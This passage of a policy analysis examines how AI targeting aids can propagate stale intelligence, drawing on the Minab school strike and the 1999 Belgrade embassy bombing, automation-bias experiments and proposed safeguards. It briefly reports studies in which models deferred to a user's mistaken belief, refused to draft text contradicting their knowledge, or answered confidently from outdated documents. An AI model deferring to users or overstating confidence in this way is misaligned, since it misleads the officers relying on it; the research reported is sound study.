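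Under a rule that surfaces conflicts, the system gathers every statement about the location, detects that "naval facility" and "school" are different functions, and shows the officer both, with their dates, instead of choosing one. *MoM* (2026) tested a system of this kind on 140 pairs of reports that placed the same object in different locations, and it flagged every conflict. A system that kept only the latest entry gave one confident answer, which was right half the time. After later evidence had resolved the conflicts, the conflict-tracking system answered 97.9% of the questions correctly.

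Conflicts between real documents are less clear-cut. A naval base can contain a school, so both descriptions might be true. *DRAGged into Conflicts* (2025) recommends that a model favour the newer source if a fact has changed, but present both sides of a genuine dispute. The ten documents don't show whether the site changed or the analyst made a mistake, so the officer should see both descriptions.

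*Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested fixed rules for handling contradictory entries. The rules reduced wrong overwrites by 68% in one test and 45% in another, compared with always keeping the latest entry, but they left more cases undecided. Somebody has to investigate those cases, and a busy headquarters may have hundreds of them.

If the analyst wrote the note in a separate tool that the index doesn't cover, as reportedly happened with the school in Minab, similarity search returns nine naval reports and not the note. Both recency formulas reorder the same nine reports, and the conflict rule finds no conflict. The screen could then accurately show the officer that all nine sources agree. A better model or scoring formula wouldn't fix this. The system can retrieve the correction only if someone connects the tool to the index or gets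 the correction into the database.

### How old training data affects retrieval

The searches described so far were based on the officer's question, but many systems let the model write its own queries. A model whose training data describe a naval base on Pier Road might search for "Pier Road naval base" and miss the note, which a neutral query about the address would have found.

Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, measured how a user's mistaken belief affects a model's accuracy. They wrote small collections of documents about fictional people and events, with evidence for a right and a wrong answer. In some trials, the user said they believed the wrong answer but weren't sure, and asked the model to check. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 42 percentage points, mainly because its searches found evidence against the user's belief much less often.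 Claude Opus 5 and two Claude Sonnet models showed no detectable loss. Claude Haiku 4.5 still found and opened the documents that contradicted the user, but its accuracy fell by 15 points.

The wrong belief came from the user, so some of the models may have been deferring to the user. When the models had to state their own guess before searching, the effects were smaller and less consistent. But a guess about a fictional event isn't based on training data, and a model might hold more firmly to something it had seen in hundreds of documents.

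Xiao and Yu also tried telling the models to search for evidence against their leading answer. This raised accuracy by 23 points for Qwen3-Next and 30 for GLM-5. MiniMax M2.5 also opened opposing documents more often, but its accuracy fell by 10.5 points. The instruction is easy to add and worth trying, but it needs testing on the model being used.

Bakke and Heggelund (2025), in *(Fact) Check Your Bias*, studied a fact-checking system that has a model write an imaginary article about a claim and then searches for similar real text. They prompted the model to write supporting, opposing or neutral articles. About half the evidence that each version retrieved was unique to it, but the final verdicts stayed much the same. The model sometimes refused to write in support of a claim that contradicted its knowledge. In a targeting system, such a refusal could prevent the search for a report showing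 that the model's knowledge was out of date.

A model's old knowledge can also make a correct new document look implausible. Wu and colleagues found that models were less likely to accept a document's answer the further it was from their own answer, and the more confident they had been in their own. This protects them from absurd errors in documents, but a real change can look just as unlikely as an error. A model with a lot of training data about a famous naval base might discount a single note that the base is now a school. For an obscure building, the model would have little prior knowledge, and the nine old reports would be the bigger problem.

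If the search finds nothing useful, the model may answer from its training instead. Xie and colleagues gave models only irrelevant passages and offered "uncertain" as a possible answer. ChatGPT chose it in 72% to 84% of cases and gave its remembered answer in 10% or fewer. Llama2-7B almost never chose it and took its answer from the irrelevant text more than 90% of the time. Both models are old, but the somewhat newer ones that Ouyang and colleagues tested also tended to express uncertainty when the search found neither the current nor the outdated version of a fact. When it found only the outdated version, they often gave confident wrong answers. A search that finds nothing useful may therefore be safer than one that finds only outdated information, as long as the software lets the model answer "uncertain".

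## Tests of human reviewers and automated image comparison

If the search misses the analyst's note about the school on Pier Road, a reviewer who doubts the record or software that detects a change in the site's appearance could still reveal the mistake. Researchers have tested both people and software, but mostly on easier tasks than finding a school at a site that a database lists as a naval base.

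### How people respond to wrong advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer without enough checking. A reviewer makes an error of commission by approving a target because the software recommended it, even though the picture shows a playground. A reviewer makes an error of omission by never looking at the picture because the software raised no alarm. People can also trust machines too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion.

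Both tendencies have contributed to deaths. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) cites two accidents in 2003 in which Patriot air-defence missiles killed three people. The Patriot's identification system had failed, and the established practice was to rely on its automated settings. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the opposite tendency in the crew of the USS Vincennes, who rejected correct information from the ship's combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988.

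Horowitz and Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Each person had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten rounds with partly hidden aircraft and 7 or 10 seconds to answer. In most of the ten rounds, participants then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was correct and whether they described the adviser as extensively tested or still in testing.

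People changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. The chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge can make people overconfident in AI.

These figures include changes from a wrong answer to a right one, so they measure how much people rely on advice, not how often it misleads them. The task also seems to have been too hard for most participants, who averaged 2.65 correct answers in the five practice rounds, when guessing would have averaged 2.5. Someone who can't tell the aircraft apart has a good reason to take advice, so much of this switching may not be bias.

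### The West Point experiment

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They measured automation bias only in the easier rounds with AI advice, because a feature of the aircraft was completely hidden in the harder ones and nobody could check the advice against the picture.

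| Group | Correct in practice | Followed wrong AI advice, share of all these rounds | Followed wrong AI advice, share of rounds where it was wrong (adjusted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young public | 52% | 9.0% | 18.2% |
| Cadets | 77% | 3.9% | 8.3% |

The last column is the most useful because it covers only rounds where the advice was wrong. It also adjusts for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. The cadets' figure is based on only 20 mistakes, and its plausible range is roughly 4% to 12%.

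The cadets and the public appeared to reject correct advice at about the same rate, in roughly 45% of rounds. That figure probably overstates algorithm aversion. The cadets completed about 1,180 easy rounds and received AI advice in about 44% of them, which is roughly 520. The analysis covers 516 rounds, so it seems to include those where the advice matched the cadet's first answer. If so, a cadet who started with the right answer and kept it would count as having rejected correct advice.

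The experiment can't show that military training caused the cadets' better results. West Point selects its students, and the cadets took the test three years after the public did, when AI was much more familiar. The cadets were also better at recognising the aircraft, although practice scores did not predict who followed wrong advice.

Results from the public overstated the cadets' error rate by a factor of two, so they are only a rough guide to how trained staff would perform. Experienced analysts might make fewer errors than the cadets, since they know what a barracks or a depot usually looks like. But there are also reasons to expect more errors in real target reviews. The test took a median of 12 minutes, while a reviewer before a war may go through records for days. The advice in the test was also wrong about half the time, whereas a target database is probably right about most of its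 sites. A research review cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make significantly more of these errors when automation is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies.

The 8.3% doesn't mean that trained reviewers would catch 92% of stale records, because the cadets had a guide to three features of each aircraft and could see the evidence they needed. A reviewer looking at the roof of the invented compound has no such guide, and nothing in the picture shows that the depot has become a clinic.

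### What reviewers see first

Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to the first answer one encounters. A reviewer who reads "naval base" before looking at a picture may mistake a playground for a drill yard. In the aircraft experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the recommendation, so the experiments didn't measure anchoring on an existing assessment. Making people commit to an answer first may also have reduced anchoring.

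Participants couldn't change their answers when no recommendation arrived, so the experiments couldn't measure errors of omission either. This is a serious gap because some staff at Central Command reportedly expected Maven to detect outdated intelligence by itself. Skipping a check because Maven raised no alarm would be an error of omission.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment on whether showing reviewers the age or source of the evidence helps them catch stale records. The closest evidence is that cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. The description made almost no difference to the young members of the public in the sample. Trained staff may therefore pay attention to a short label about reliability.

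The label in this experiment was unrelated to accuracy because the researchers chose at random which recommendations were right. An "extensively tested" adviser was therefore no more accurate than one still in testing. The cadets were sensible to consider the label, but it gave them false reassurance. A record marked "reviewed 2022" could mislead a careful officer in the same way if its only photograph is from 2014.

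A fairly simple experiment could directly test whether seeing the observation date helps analysts catch stale records. Researchers could give two groups of analysts the same records, some of them stale, and show one group the observation date and the other the date of the last review. They would then compare how many stale records each group caught.

### Comparing two pictures of one place

Change detection means comparing images of the same place from different dates. The software first aligns the images so that each point on the ground is in the same position in both. It then marks the areas that differ by more than a set amount. Shadows, seasons and camera angles also create differences, so developers use examples to train the software to ignore them. Some newer models describe the change in a sentence.

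SCSP's *Sensing the Threat 2026* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, calls automated image comparison mature and says the problem is slow adoption by American intelligence and defence organisations. This may well be right for finding new buildings or tracking vehicles, but a change in what people do inside an existing building is much harder to detect, and the usual training data are not designed for it.

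*VLRS-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models reason about satellite images, describes several of these datasets. Developers use SpaceNet7, which has more than 11 million building annotations, to train software to track construction and demolition. The xView2 dataset pairs images from before and after disasters and grades the damage to each building from 0 to 3. The labels in SECOND show what each part of an image changed from and to, with classes such as water, bare soil, trees, buildings and playgrounds.

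Suppose software trained on all three compares a 2014 image of the invented compound with one from 2026. The main building is still standing, is undamaged and would still be classed as a building. The software could get every label right and still not detect that the depot is now a clinic. A school might be easier to detect, because SECOND has a class for playgrounds and the software could detect one that had replaced bare soil. The best visible clues to a building's new use may be in its yard, at its gates or on the road outside.

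False alarms are the other difficulty. *Stateful Visual Encoders for Vision-Language Models* (2026) trains a model to describe changes between satellite images, and roughly half of the training captions report no change. A mix that is useful for training can give a misleading picture of how software will perform on a target list, where far fewer sites have changed use.

Suppose a program catches 90% of the sites that have become civilian but also flags 20% of the others. In a test with 500 changed sites and 500 unchanged ones, it would raise 550 alarms, of which 450, or 82%, would be correct. If only ten of 1,000 sites had become civilian, the same program would find nine of them and raise 198 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 23 would be correct. The program's error rates are the same in both cases, but reviewers in the second would soon learn to expect alarms to be false.

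### Recognising what a building is for

Software can also try to identify a building's function from a single recent image, without comparing it to an older one. Functional Map of the World, a collection of about a million satellite images released in 2018, supports this work. Its categories include educational institutions and military facilities.

Models trained on such images can do worse in later years and in other regions. In *WILDS* (2021), Koh, Sagawa and colleagues trained a model on the collection's images from before 2013. It was right about 60% of the time on other images from those years and 53% of the time on images from 2016 onwards. It was right only about 32% of the time on the later images from Africa, its weakest region. Models have improved greatly since then, so these figures don't describe current ones. But a military buying a newer model should still ask for its accuracy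 in the country where it expects to fight.

Projects backed by UNICEF use software to find schools in satellite images that are missing from maps, and people check its suggestions. This shows that schools can be recognisable from above. However, a program trained on purpose-built schools may rely on features such as long classroom blocks around a yard. Schools in former barracks could lack these features, and they are the schools most likely to have stale target records.

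General-purpose vision-language models, which can examine a picture and answer questions about it, might do better because they can combine many small clues. But their scores on satellite images are hard to apply to targeting. *DisasterInsight* (Tehrani et al., 2026) points out that existing tests mainly cover descriptions of whole scenes and broad questions, and include little on what individual buildings are used for. A model could correctly describe "a dense urban area with several large buildings" and still fail to identify which one is the school.

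More kinds of evidence would help. Frank Whitworth, then director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), NIMA's successor, told Defense One (2025) that distinguishing combatants from non-combatants requires "layers" of data. For a building, these could include images from different hours, a school register and local websites. A schoolyard in Iran would be empty in an image taken on a Friday, the weekly day off.

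### Maven's accuracy figures

The 2024 accuracy figures for Maven, about 60% against 84% for human analysts, are too old to describe the system in late 2026. *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence*, an undated NGA page about the agency's programs, lists improving Maven's models to "meet or exceed human" performance among the objectives NGA has helped with. The page gives no score, and there appear to be no newer public figures.

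Even a current score for identifying objects would be of little use in judging the effect of stale records. In 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, which killed two men and badly injured a third. According to Shabibi, they were farm labourers driving home from an olive press. The US military rejected the survivor's claim of civilian harm. If his account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle but could not identify the men inside as civilians.

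A program's confidence score cannot safely replace testing. Air Force Times describes an experimental Air Force targeting program from 2021 that was right about 25% of the time in real conditions but gave a confidence score of 90%. A general said the program failed because it had been given the wrong training data. An officer who saw only the confidence score would have had no reason to check further.

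### Would AI have caught the error at Minab?

Albergotti wrote in March 2026 that AI would be unlikely to make the error behind the Minab strike. He argued that AI can take in far more information than human reviewers can, and that a closer look at satellite images or an internet search could have prevented the strike. Whether image comparison would have worked depends on which pictures the software received.

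The Philadelphia Inquirer carried an analysis of when the changes at the site became visible. Separate entrances appeared between mid-2015 and early 2016, and a play area was visible by 2017. In 2022 new walls separated what is now a clinic from the neighbouring buildings. With a clear picture from just before the strike, the results would have depended on the age of the older picture:

| Date of older picture | Changes a comparison could reveal |
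|---|---|
| 2013 | The wall around the school, separate entrances, the play area and the clinic's walls |
| Early 2019 | The clinic's walls |
| 2023 | None of these |

If the New York Times' seven-year-old imagery dates from early 2019, the school was already there in the older picture, so even perfect software would not have detected the building's conversion from base to school. It could have flagged the clinic's new walls, which might have prompted someone to look at the whole site. To detect the conversion, the software would have needed a picture from when the building still belonged to the base.

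Someone also had to run the comparison, and reviewers normally requested one only for sites they already doubted. The claim is much stronger if the military automatically compares pictures of every fixed target.

The program would produce many false alarms, but probably not too many to check. In the 1,000-site example, it raised 207 alarms. At half an hour each, checking them would take one analyst about 13 working days, which is feasible for a list that planners prepare months before a war. At 20,000 sites, the work would take one analyst roughly a year. The greater danger is that reviewers dismiss the alarms because so few are correct, or that commanders bypass them, as they reportedly did with the warnings about old intelligence in Iran.

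Asking a vision-language model what the building was used for would not have required an older picture. With murals, a playground and perhaps children visible, a current model might well have classified it as a school. Nobody appears to have published this test on the Minab images. The test would need to include similar pictures of working barracks, because without them a model that labelled every building with a sports ground a school would pass.

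A search of public sources might have been even easier. Air Force Times, citing Reuters, reports that the school had its own website and was active on social media. But the building stood less than 100 yards from the naval installation, so the software would have had to match the school to the right building. Flagging every target within 100 yards of a school would raise many alarms in towns, while requiring an exact match could miss a school whose map pin was slightly misplaced.

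Albergotti's claim is therefore plausible for software that checks every site, has a suitable older picture or access to public sources, and sends its alarms to someone with time to investigate. It is not plausible for AI in general, because software that recommends targets from an old record, as Maven reportedly did at Minab, can make the same error as a person who trusts that record, however good its image recognition is.

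## What guarantees an AI decision aid would need

Whether a decision aid catches an outdated record depends partly on what its buyer requires. Just Security warned that if Maven took in the old label on the Minab school without verification, the software may have given the error "a false aura of analytical confidence". A general promise of accuracy would not prevent this, because software can accurately copy an outdated record.

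Each of the ten requirements below is specific enough for a tester to show that a product fails it. Existing rules and bills before Congress contain parts of some of them, but nobody appears to have proposed the full set for targeting software. Requirements without a named proposer are inferences from the strikes and experiments already described.

### Dates, age limits and refusals

Every statement about a site should include the date of the observation behind it. For the invented compound, the label would read "ammunition depot, photographed March 2014", with no mention of the 2022 edit. The software should store this date with the statement and copy it to every summary, map label and ranked list, without relying on a language model to repeat it. A tester could pick a few hundred statements from the screen, trace each to its source, and count how many show the right date. Some entries in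 old databases will have no observation date because the analyst never entered one. Their labels should read "date unknown" instead of showing the date of the last edit.

People can ignore a date, but an age limit would keep a target off the strike list once the evidence of its function was too old. American commands already have to set such limits, but software could enforce them and vary them by type of site. With the invented rates of change used earlier, 0.2% a year for large bases and 8.2% for rented offices, the ageing formula would keep the risk of a stale record at 1% by allowing evidence five years old for a base but only about six weeks old for an office. Testers would submit records just inside and just outside each limit, then check that no expired record reached a strike list by any route, including an exported spreadsheet.

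Commanders will need a way to override the limit in an emergency, and they may use it for everything. In Iran they reportedly bypassed automatic warnings about old intelligence. A block that one officer could lift for a whole list at once would probably have made no difference. Lifting the block for each target separately, with a written reason, takes more effort, and someone outside the command could monitor how often officers do it.

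Many people will ask the aid about a building without opening the strike list. If all the evidence is past its age limit, the aid should refuse to state what the building is used for now. It could still report that a photograph from March 2014 showed a depot and that it has nothing newer. The software should check the dates before the model writes anything, because models given only outdated documents often answer confidently. Tests should also include sites with recent evidence, because otherwise an aid that refused every question would pass. Refusing does little good if the officer can still read the old label on the map.

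The aid should also disclose the model's stated cutoff, its measured effective cutoff for the region, and when the index last copied each source. Testers can compare the index dates with the system's logs and measure the effective cutoff with questions about dated local events. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump signed on 5 June, covers a small part of this. It directs agencies to ensure that no company can materially change a military AI system without the government's knowledge and approval. The Pentagon should therefore know which model it is running, but the order does not require it to tell the officer using the aid. The index date should not appear next to the description of a building, where a reader could mistake it for the age of the evidence.

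### Sources, conflicts and the model's memory

Reviewers in 1999 compared two sets of coordinates that came from the same estimate. To avoid treating repeated information as independent confirmation, an aid should count observations instead of documents. If nine reports on a naval base all rely on one photograph, the screen should show one source. Testers could rewrite a single report in five different ways, add all five versions to a test index and check how many confirmations the aid counts.

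Intelligence agencies make this harder by hiding the identities of their informants, sometimes from each other. Two agencies may be paying the same person, and the software could not detect it. At least one source should also directly concern what people do in the building.

When sources disagree about a site's function, the aid should show each version with its date and leave the choice to a person. Researchers have built systems that do this for reports about where objects are. A tester would plant pairs of contradictory reports and count how many pairs the aid displayed.

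Displaying a conflict in the data doesn't guarantee that anyone will act on it. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, writes that the combat system of the USS Vincennes showed an Iranian airliner with a fighter jet's icon, and that the crew fired despite hard data that contradicted the icon. Kahn and colleagues instead write that the crew rejected correct information from the system. In both accounts, the crew had the information they needed. A reviewer should therefore have to resolve the conflict in writing before the target can move forward, although reviewers in a large headquarters could start pasting in a stock sentence.

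The aid should not rely on a model's training data for facts about a particular site. Each statement about a site would need a link to a retrieved passage, and the software would delete any statement without one. The simplest test is to remove every document about a well-known base from a test index and ask the aid what the base is used for. It should answer that it has no record of the base. Testers should also check that the linked passages support the statements, since a model can attach a real citation to a claim that came from its training data.

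This rule can't entirely stop a model from relying on memory, because the model still needs background knowledge to read a report. If that knowledge is out of date, the model might mistake a renamed rescue service for soldiers. In the medical experiment described earlier, telling a model to trust documents over its memory also made it more likely to repeat outdated documents. The rule is therefore risky in a system that sets no age limits on its documents.

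### Corrections, trials and logs

An analyst who spots an error in any tool should be able to send a correction to the authoritative database with one click. The Joint Chiefs of Staff already require a change request from people who produce target folders. Software could extend this to everyone, attach the evidence, and suspend the target until the responsible office answers. A good test would be a drill in which testers enter a correction in each tool and time how long it takes to reach the authoritative database and every copy.

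Suspending a target whenever anyone objects would give each analyst a temporary veto, and some objections will be wrong. That seems acceptable for fixed sites if the office reviewing objections has to answer within a day or two. The worse danger is that an office with a long queue will close objections without investigating them.

Trials with planted stale records would test the whole system, including the people. Reviewers would process records as usual, with a few stale ones mixed in. The stale records should be rare because people check more carefully when they expect errors. Airport security agencies do something similar when software adds images of fake weapons to X-rays of real luggage. The bills before Congress call for realistic testing, but only in general terms.

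These trials need many planted records. If reviewers caught all of 60 planted records, the true miss rate could still be about 5%. Showing that it was below 1% would take about 300 records without a miss. The trials should also run on a copy of the system, because someone might strike a planted target on the real list. But reviewers who know they are using a copy may behave better than usual, so the results would probably somewhat overstate their normal performance.

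Finally, for each decision, the system should log the version of the record, the passages retrieved, the model used, what the screen displayed and who overrode any warning. Auditors could pick past decisions at random and try to reconstruct what the officer saw. Even a complete log can't show whether the officer read the screen. The log would also be of little use to the public if the military kept it secret, as it has so far done with its report on Minab.

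### Would they have stopped the two strikes?

| Guarantee | Belgrade, 1999 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Observation dates | No, because the mistaken estimate was only weeks old | Only if someone had acted on the date |
| Age limits with a block | Only if the limits had covered the no-strike list, where the embassy's entry was about three years out of date | Yes, if the limit was under seven years, the new check covered the building's use and nobody overrode the block |
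| Independent sources | Probably, if the rule had covered location as well as function | Yes, if one source had to come from outside the military's databases |
| Write-back | Yes, if someone had entered the address from the 1997 report as a correction | Yes, if the 2019 flag had reached the responsible office and the office had accepted it |
| Display of conflicts | Yes, if the software had matched the embassy's true address to the target's coordinates | Yes, if the search had covered the analyst's tool or Iranian websites |
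| No use of model memory | No, because no language model was involved | No, because no account blames a model's memory |
| Model and index dates | No | No |
| Refusal to answer | No, because the estimate was new | Yes, if planners had asked about the building and accepted the refusal |
| Planted stale records | Only indirectly, by exposing the circular check beforehand | Only indirectly, by teaching staff that Maven did not catch old records |
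| Logs | No, though they would have helped investigators | No, though they could show what reviewers saw |

Write-back looks like the most worthwhile guarantee, since in both cases someone in the American government already had the right information. The power to suspend a target might also have saved the embassy, because the call to Naples by the officer who doubted the target would then have had some effect.

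The Belgrade column is less certain where it depends on matching an address to coordinates, because the CIA officer got that step wrong. A modern digital map would make the matching much easier.

The table also makes these guarantees look more effective than a new case would, since several of them come from studying the Belgrade and Minab strikes. The next error may be of a kind that nobody has thought to plant in a trial. The ban on model memory, however, scores badly only because neither strike was a test of it.

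### What existing rules require

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (current version 2023). It covers autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, so a decision aid that proposes a building and leaves the rest to people and missiles seems to fall outside it. A cruise missile that destroyed a school could still comply fully with the directive if it flew exactly to the coordinates an officer chose.

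Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that AI in the Iran war already automates or advises on steps before anyone fires, which are hard to fit into definitions built around the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would go further by treating the chain of software behind a strike as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring tools like Maven under weapons review, but reviewers would still need to check how old the software's data is.

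Trump's June order gave the Pentagon 90 days, until early September, to update the directive, but no new version appears to have come out by early December. In a letter to Hegseth, Senator Ruben Gallego had asked how the update would treat "targeting recommendations produced by AI-enabled decision support systems" (Gallego, 2026). His question was about friendly fire, though he also asked which civilian-harm staff were working on such systems. He had received no answer when NOTUS published *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* the following week. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with its operator and the chain of command, "not within the software itself".

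The White House order also requires military AI to be reliable, which it defines as performing "as required, without failure, under given conditions". By that definition, an aid that accurately summarises an out-of-date record is reliable unless the requirements include using up-to-date information. The order rescinded the Biden administration's memorandum on national security AI and the accompanying guidance. It called for standard testing methods within 120 days, by early October, but allows agencies to classify them. It also calls for faster adoption of new models, which could at least shorten the time that old ones stay on classified networks.

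American intelligence sourcing standards come closer to what is needed. The 2015 version of Intelligence Community Directive 203 requires analysts to describe what affects the quality of their sources, including the "age and continued currency of information". Its companion, Directive 206, requires citations. But both concern analytic reports, and they probably do not cover a one-line label on a map or a summary that a model writes on request. Extending these familiar rules to software output would be a modest change.

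In 2024, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency announced a pilot programme to accredit AI models that analyse satellite imagery. Accreditation can show that a detector recognises vehicles well enough for its intended use, but it doesn't check the database entries displayed alongside the detector's results.

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, has recommended that AI support human judgment and that people have enough time to exercise it. The advice is not binding, and it would have been hard to follow on the first day of the war in Iran.

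### Bills before Congress

Of the Senate bills introduced in June 2026, Kirsten Gillibrand's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act* fits decision aids best. It expressly covers "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations" (U.S. Senate, 2026). A very senior official would have to approve such a tool in writing after realistic testing, a legal review and documentation of its known limitations. The bill would also require logs and continuous monitoring.

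The bill might still not cover stale data. Its list of serious incidents includes the poisoning, corruption or unauthorised alteration of the documents a model retrieves. A record that has become wrong because nobody updated it for ten years isn't clearly any of these.

Chris Coons and Jack Reed introduced a rival bill, the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*. It would require monitoring for changes in "operational environment, data inputs, and use" that could make a system fail. This is the closest any of these texts comes to a rule about out-of-date data. But the bill exempts autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", and lawyers could dispute whether that exemption covers Maven. An approval would last three years, and the Pentagon could waive an updated legal review during a conflict. Mark Kelly's U.S. Senate bill, *S. 4682* (2026), is narrower, since its title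 limits it to autonomous weapons.

The Coons and Reed text has advanced furthest. The Senate Armed Services Committee put much of it into its draft of the annual defence bill, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). The draft would require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection. It would also create a central register of failures and near misses, so that when an analyst discovers a school at the last minute, other commands could learn from it.

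The House committee's version leaves more to the Pentagon. *Lawmakers Eye Four-Star Command for Unmanned, Autonomous Systems*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, describes a House amendment that would extend Pentagon policy to AI used for "target development, weaponeering, or engagement recommendation". That wording clearly includes decision aids but doesn't specify what the policy should say.

*Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compares the House defence bill, which the full House had passed by mid-October, with the Senate committee's draft. Congress was still working on the legislation in early December, so none of these provisions appears to be law.

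### What the guarantees would cost

Fresh imagery and people to examine it are scarce in wartime. Suppose a command wants to strike 1,000 sites on the first day, and the evidence for 300 of them is seven years old, which is past the age limit. If 1% of sites change each year, about 20 of those 300 records are stale. Blocking all 300 strikes would therefore delay about 280 whose records are still accurate, and many of the 20 changed sites might still be military sites of another kind.

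Rechecking takes up analysts' and satellites' time, but planners can do most of it before the war. At half an hour each, 300 sites would take four analysts about a week. Some of the evidence can come from registers, websites or people who know the area, which leaves satellites free to look for missile launchers. If time is short, analysts could start with sites in towns, where a mistake is most likely to kill civilians, and commanders could postpone strikes on the rest.

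Limits would hinder urgent strikes less than might be expected, because urgent targets have usually just been seen, so the evidence for them is recent. If soldiers fire rockets from an old warehouse, the launch is new evidence of what the warehouse is for. The difficult case is a headquarters that commanders want to destroy by surprise in the first hour, before its staff leave. An override makes sense there, as long as commanders don't use a few such buildings to justify releasing the whole list.

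A recent date can also be falsely reassuring, because a reviewer may mark a record "current" after seeing an unchanged roof, without confirming how the site is used. It would help to record separately when somebody last saw the site and when somebody last confirmed its use. This still depends on reviewers being honest, and one with 50 records left at the end of the day may well update both dates after only looking at the site. Only an audit or a planted record would reveal this.

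Because public sources can be wrong or manipulated, no website should be enough to confirm a target or remove a place from the no-strike list. If a website places a school at a target, however, the system could suspend the target until an analyst checks it. An enemy could still cause delays by spreading false listings. A command can tolerate some wasted analyst time more easily than a strike on a school, but if false listings became common, the command would have to give more weight to other evidence.

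### Does the Pentagon already have the tools?

Crootof, a law professor, argued on the website Lawfare in April that the American military "already has the tools it needs" to use AI responsibly and reduce civilian harm, but lacks institutional commitment. She points to the civilian-harm plan of 2022, after which the Pentagon issued a formal policy and hired about 166 people. She also cites a study of more than 2,000 incidents, which found that misidentification caused half of all civilian-harm incidents in Afghanistan. As the rate of civilian harm in special operations fell, the share of successful missions rose. Better intelligence could explain both trends, so they don't prove that protecting civilians makes missions succeed, but they are evidence against the idea that the two goals conflict.

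Later reporting on Minab mostly supports her, since commanders reportedly had warnings and bypassed them. No new invention was necessary to avoid the strike.

Her claim that the Pentagon scrapped its policies is slightly too strong. The Department of Defense's *DTM-26-001* (2026), a memo from June, still lists the 2023 civilian-harm instruction among its references. The instruction therefore seems to remain formally in place, though it will do little if hardly anyone remains to carry it out.

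Belgrade is harder for her argument, because Tenet had already called for accurate databases and the embassy's entry stayed wrong. Commitment at the top has to reach the person who updates an address. Some tools were also missing at Minab, where the analyst's software had no link to the target database, and a commander's concern for civilians could not have made the 2019 note visible.

Crootof also proposes a system to compensate civilians harmed by accidents in war, partly because payments would encourage more care. Victims deserve compensation whether or not it changes behaviour. But the United States paid $32.5 million over the Belgrade bombing and still went to war in 2026 with old target records, so compensation alone is unlikely to keep a database current. Contractors may have even less reason to worry because, as Crootof notes, the government shields them from product liability. Palantir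 has said that finding deficiencies in the intelligence is not its job, so a contract would have to assign that work to someone.

Crootof is right that commitment matters more than any single feature, since leaders can override a block, close correction requests unread and cancel trials. The guarantees would make a lack of commitment easier to detect if an outsider counted the overrides, the unanswered corrections and the planted records that reviewers missed. The Senate committee would give much of the testing to the Pentagon's office of operational testing, but Liang reports that the Pentagon's budget request for the year cut that office's funding by two-thirds.
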